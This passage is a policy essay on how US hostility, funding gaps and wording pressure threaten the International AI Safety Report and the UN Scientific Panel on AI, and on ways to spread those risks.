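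By leaving the IPCC, the United States also gives up its delegates' say in the wording of the panel's summaries. The AI bodies can't offer governments that kind of influence, so a hostile government loses little by staying away from them.

### Washington and the two AI bodies

The United States backed the first full edition of the Safety Report. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that it had declined to back the second, and its reasons are unclear. The second edition came out anyway, before that month's summit in Delhi.

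The United States changed its position on the UN Panel within six months. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Panel without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States cast the only vote against another text at the same session, so it was willing to oppose a text alone that day but chose not to do so over the AI Panel.

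In February 2026 the US delegate demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records her "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called both the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

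The list was approved by 117 states. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The United States lost heavily, though 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The UN Panel could have done little to meet the American objection, because the US delegate objected to the UN having such a body and linked it to the Dialogue. The Panel has no power to regulate anything. The delegate did not criticise any of its members, and it had not yet made any findings, so more careful authors would not have answered her objection.

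The list that the United States voted against included two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. Both appear as members in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report, published that July. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the vote did not oblige them to leave. A government could still pressure academics through their research grants, although there is no sign that this has happened.

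### From "safety" to "security"

The British and American governments had each set up an AI Safety Institute by early 2024, and both had renamed theirs by mid-2025. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

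The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, dropping "safety" from its name without adding "security". Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The AI summits also dropped "safety" from their names. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park was followed by an AI Action Summit in Paris and an AI Impact Summit in Delhi, though the Safety Report has kept its name.

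The British institute's new name did not protect it when Washington's policy changed. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

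The White House gave way within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a *Telegraph* report on 11 October that companies could again share models with the institute. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed this the next day. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

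This dispute was a bigger threat to the AI assessments than the vote in New York. The British institute employs most of the Safety Report's secretariat, and it is one of the few organisations outside the companies that can test a model before release. If it permanently lost that access, both assessments would have to rely even more on what the companies publish about themselves.

### What Washington will accept

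In the same fortnight the Trump administration made two agreements about AI risk. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police".

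Trump had told the General Assembly that month that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. At a summit of Pacific governments in Shenzhen on 19 November, he again opposed global regulation, while Xi Jinping asked for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

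Trump's officials were meanwhile discussing AI risk with Beijing in some detail. Before Trump's summit with Xi, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The UN Panel could not have advised them on military AI, because its mandate excludes the subject.

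The administration also wants its own assessment. At its first meeting, a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosafety and control of AI models, according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*. The same article describes plans for AI companies to report break-ins and other security failures to the government, but the task force did not discuss new laws. The report is due in 120 days, according to *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that cites the *Wall Street Journal*. That would mean early 2027, some months before the UN's next Global Dialogue.

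The US administration is more hostile to international bodies and binding rules than to the subject of AI risk, whereas it rejects climate science itself. This difference gives the AI bodies some hope, because American officials who must compare testing methods with Chinese officials could find an independent summary of the research useful. They could read it without endorsing it, which is all either AI body needs from them.

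### Does concern about AI divide by party?

A hostile government is easier to outlast if its voters do not share its hostility. Many Republican voters do share it on climate change, but American opinion has so far divided much less over AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In its earlier surveys, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats.

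In a Gallup poll that year, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. The parties differed more over whether to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in it to do so, perhaps because a Republican was president.

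These surveys predate the incidents of summer 2026 and the midterm campaign, in which AI became an issue, so opinion may have changed. Politicians still did not divide simply along party lines that autumn. UA.News reports that members of Congress from both parties had drawn attention to local opposition to data centres, which people blame for higher electricity bills.

Pollsters asked about AI, though, not about either assessment. Republicans have a much lower opinion of the UN than Democrats do, so a finding that Americans would otherwise agree on might divide them by party if it came from a UN panel. The Safety Report has less of this problem, and its authors have a better chance of reaching Republican readers, provided they do not become known as opponents of the president.

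### What each body could not do without

The two AI bodies have different weak points. The table sets out what would probably happen if either lost one of its supports.

| What it could lose | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Its parent institution | Work stops unless another government takes over from Britain | The Panel closes if the General Assembly decides in 2027 not to continue it |
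| Its main event | The summits set its deadline and supply an audience, but it could publish without them | It must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, but it could still issue thematic briefs |
| Outside money | Britain and Mila supply the staff, so the danger is the same as in the first row | One donor's exit would be manageable, but the exit of all of them could stop the work |
| Its best-known leader | Britain would have to find a new chair | The other co-chair could carry on while members elected a replacement |
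| Cooperation from companies | It could still appear, with weaker evidence about the newest models | The same |

Losing British support would stop the Safety Report most quickly, because Mila's five staff members could hardly run the whole project. British ministers currently have a strong reason to keep it. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that draws up one set of global principles for advanced AI, and LBC reports that this will be the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. But ministers also need American permission to test American models, so they might be tempted to ask for a milder chapter if the American government disliked one.

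The UN Panel is harder to close because the United States has no veto in the General Assembly. If the same states voted in 2027 as in February 2026, at least 58 of the 117 supporters would have to change sides before opponents outnumbered them. Washington can do more harm by withholding money from the UN as a whole. It is responsible for 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and in early 2026 it owed about two billion dollars of its contributions. That January, António Guterres warned member states of "imminent financial collapse". The Panel's secretariat relies on the UN's existing resources, so a general shortage could leave it underfunded even if no state voted against the Panel.

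Voluntary donors make up for some of this, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI started with only four. One of them, Spain, also offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April 2026. A change of government in Spain could therefore deprive the Panel of both a donor and a host.

Bengio's departure would disrupt both projects at once, though it would not end either. Governments also tend to call on him as a scientist. Apart from government representatives, he was the only speaker from outside the AI industry to brief the UN Security Council at its September 2026 meeting on AI. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* points out that the Council could also have invited Maria Ressa, and so heard from at least one woman and someone from the global South.

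Without help from the companies, both bodies could keep publishing for years while their reports became less useful. Readers might hardly notice, because the reports would still appear on time and cite hundreds of references. The companies' help is also where the US government has the most power, as it showed in September with a request to two companies.

### Spreading the risk

More donors would help both bodies. In 2017, when the first Trump administration was ending American contributions to the IPCC, President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that Europe would make up the difference, and the IPCC finished its Sixth Assessment Report. The UN Panel could ask for three-year pledges, so that no donor could use an annual renewal as a threat. It could also limit any one donor to a quarter of the total.

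The Safety Report needs a second host more than it needs more money. Canada is the obvious candidate because Mila is in Montreal. If the British and Canadian governments each employed half the secretariat and each had a complete set of working files, either half could finish an edition alone. This would be less efficient than one office, and the two governments might disagree about a budget or an appointment, but it would be safer than depending on whoever is in power in London.

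Rotating the chairs would make it harder to discredit an assessment by attacking one person, and it would give other scientists the experience to take over. But each change of chair also gives governments a chance to interfere. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Robert Watson replaced as IPCC chairman. The next year the US government backed Rajendra Pachauri, who beat Watson in the election. Even so, the IPCC went from saying in 2001 that people had likely caused most of the recent warming to saying in 2007, under Pachauri, that they very likely had.

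The Safety Report could avoid such contests if its senior advisers chose the next chair from outside the host government's staff, for a fixed term of two editions. Bengio could hand over one of his two posts first. The UN Panel's members already elect their own co-chairs, so governments have less influence there.

Several parallel assessments would be the best protection against the closure of any one of them. If Britain ended the Safety Report, the UN Panel could take over some of its subjects, and the Report could do the same if the Panel closed. A finding is also harder to dismiss when two groups reach it from different evidence. The two bodies now share too many people and sources for their agreement to count for much. Agreement from a third assessment, by a group that shared no members with either, would count for more.

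The American report could be that third assessment if its authors are free to write what they find. They may not be, because the president appoints the council that will produce it. A warning comes from 2025, when the US energy secretary chose five researchers to write about climate change and the energy department broke the open-meetings law. The council is at least subject to that law. Even a good American report would give ministers another assessment to choose from, and some would quote whichever suited them. The AI bodies could reduce this by publishing a short comparison soon after the American report, listing where the findings differ and which evidence explains the difference.

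### The price of pleasing a government

There is a reasonable case for choosing words that Washington can accept. An American official may ignore a document with "safety" in its title but read the same document under another name. If a new title is just as accurate and attracts more readers, refusing to change it looks vain.

The evidence that milder wording placates a hostile government is poor. The British institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025 and still lost access to new models 19 months later. It regained access after lobbying by Narayan, who said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped the talks. The UN Panel had published nothing when the United States voted against it, so milder wording could not have won that vote.

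Softening can also change what an assessment covers. The British institute dropped bias as a subject when it changed its name. Authors who expect a hostile reaction may drop a subject without being asked, and outsiders would find this much harder to detect than a rewritten sentence. If an assessment of AI risk stopped discussing loss of control to keep one government friendly, it would lose its independence, and other governments would have good reason to stop trusting the rest of it.

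A government's preferred term isn't always neutral, either. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though China's statement still called the talks an AI dialogue. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Using it for a chatbot or a tool that reads breast scans would make a claim about those systems that the evidence doesn't support.

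Authors can accept a change in wording if readers would still learn exactly the same thing. They should change a finding only in response to evidence against it, and choose subjects by how much they matter to readers. These rules should apply to requests from friendly governments too. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members, China's delegate asked them to make capacity-building a "core issue", and that November they published a brief on it. Many developing countries wanted the same thing and the subject deserves attention, so the choice was probably sound. The Panel could remove any doubt by publishing every government's requests, including those it turned down, along with its answers.
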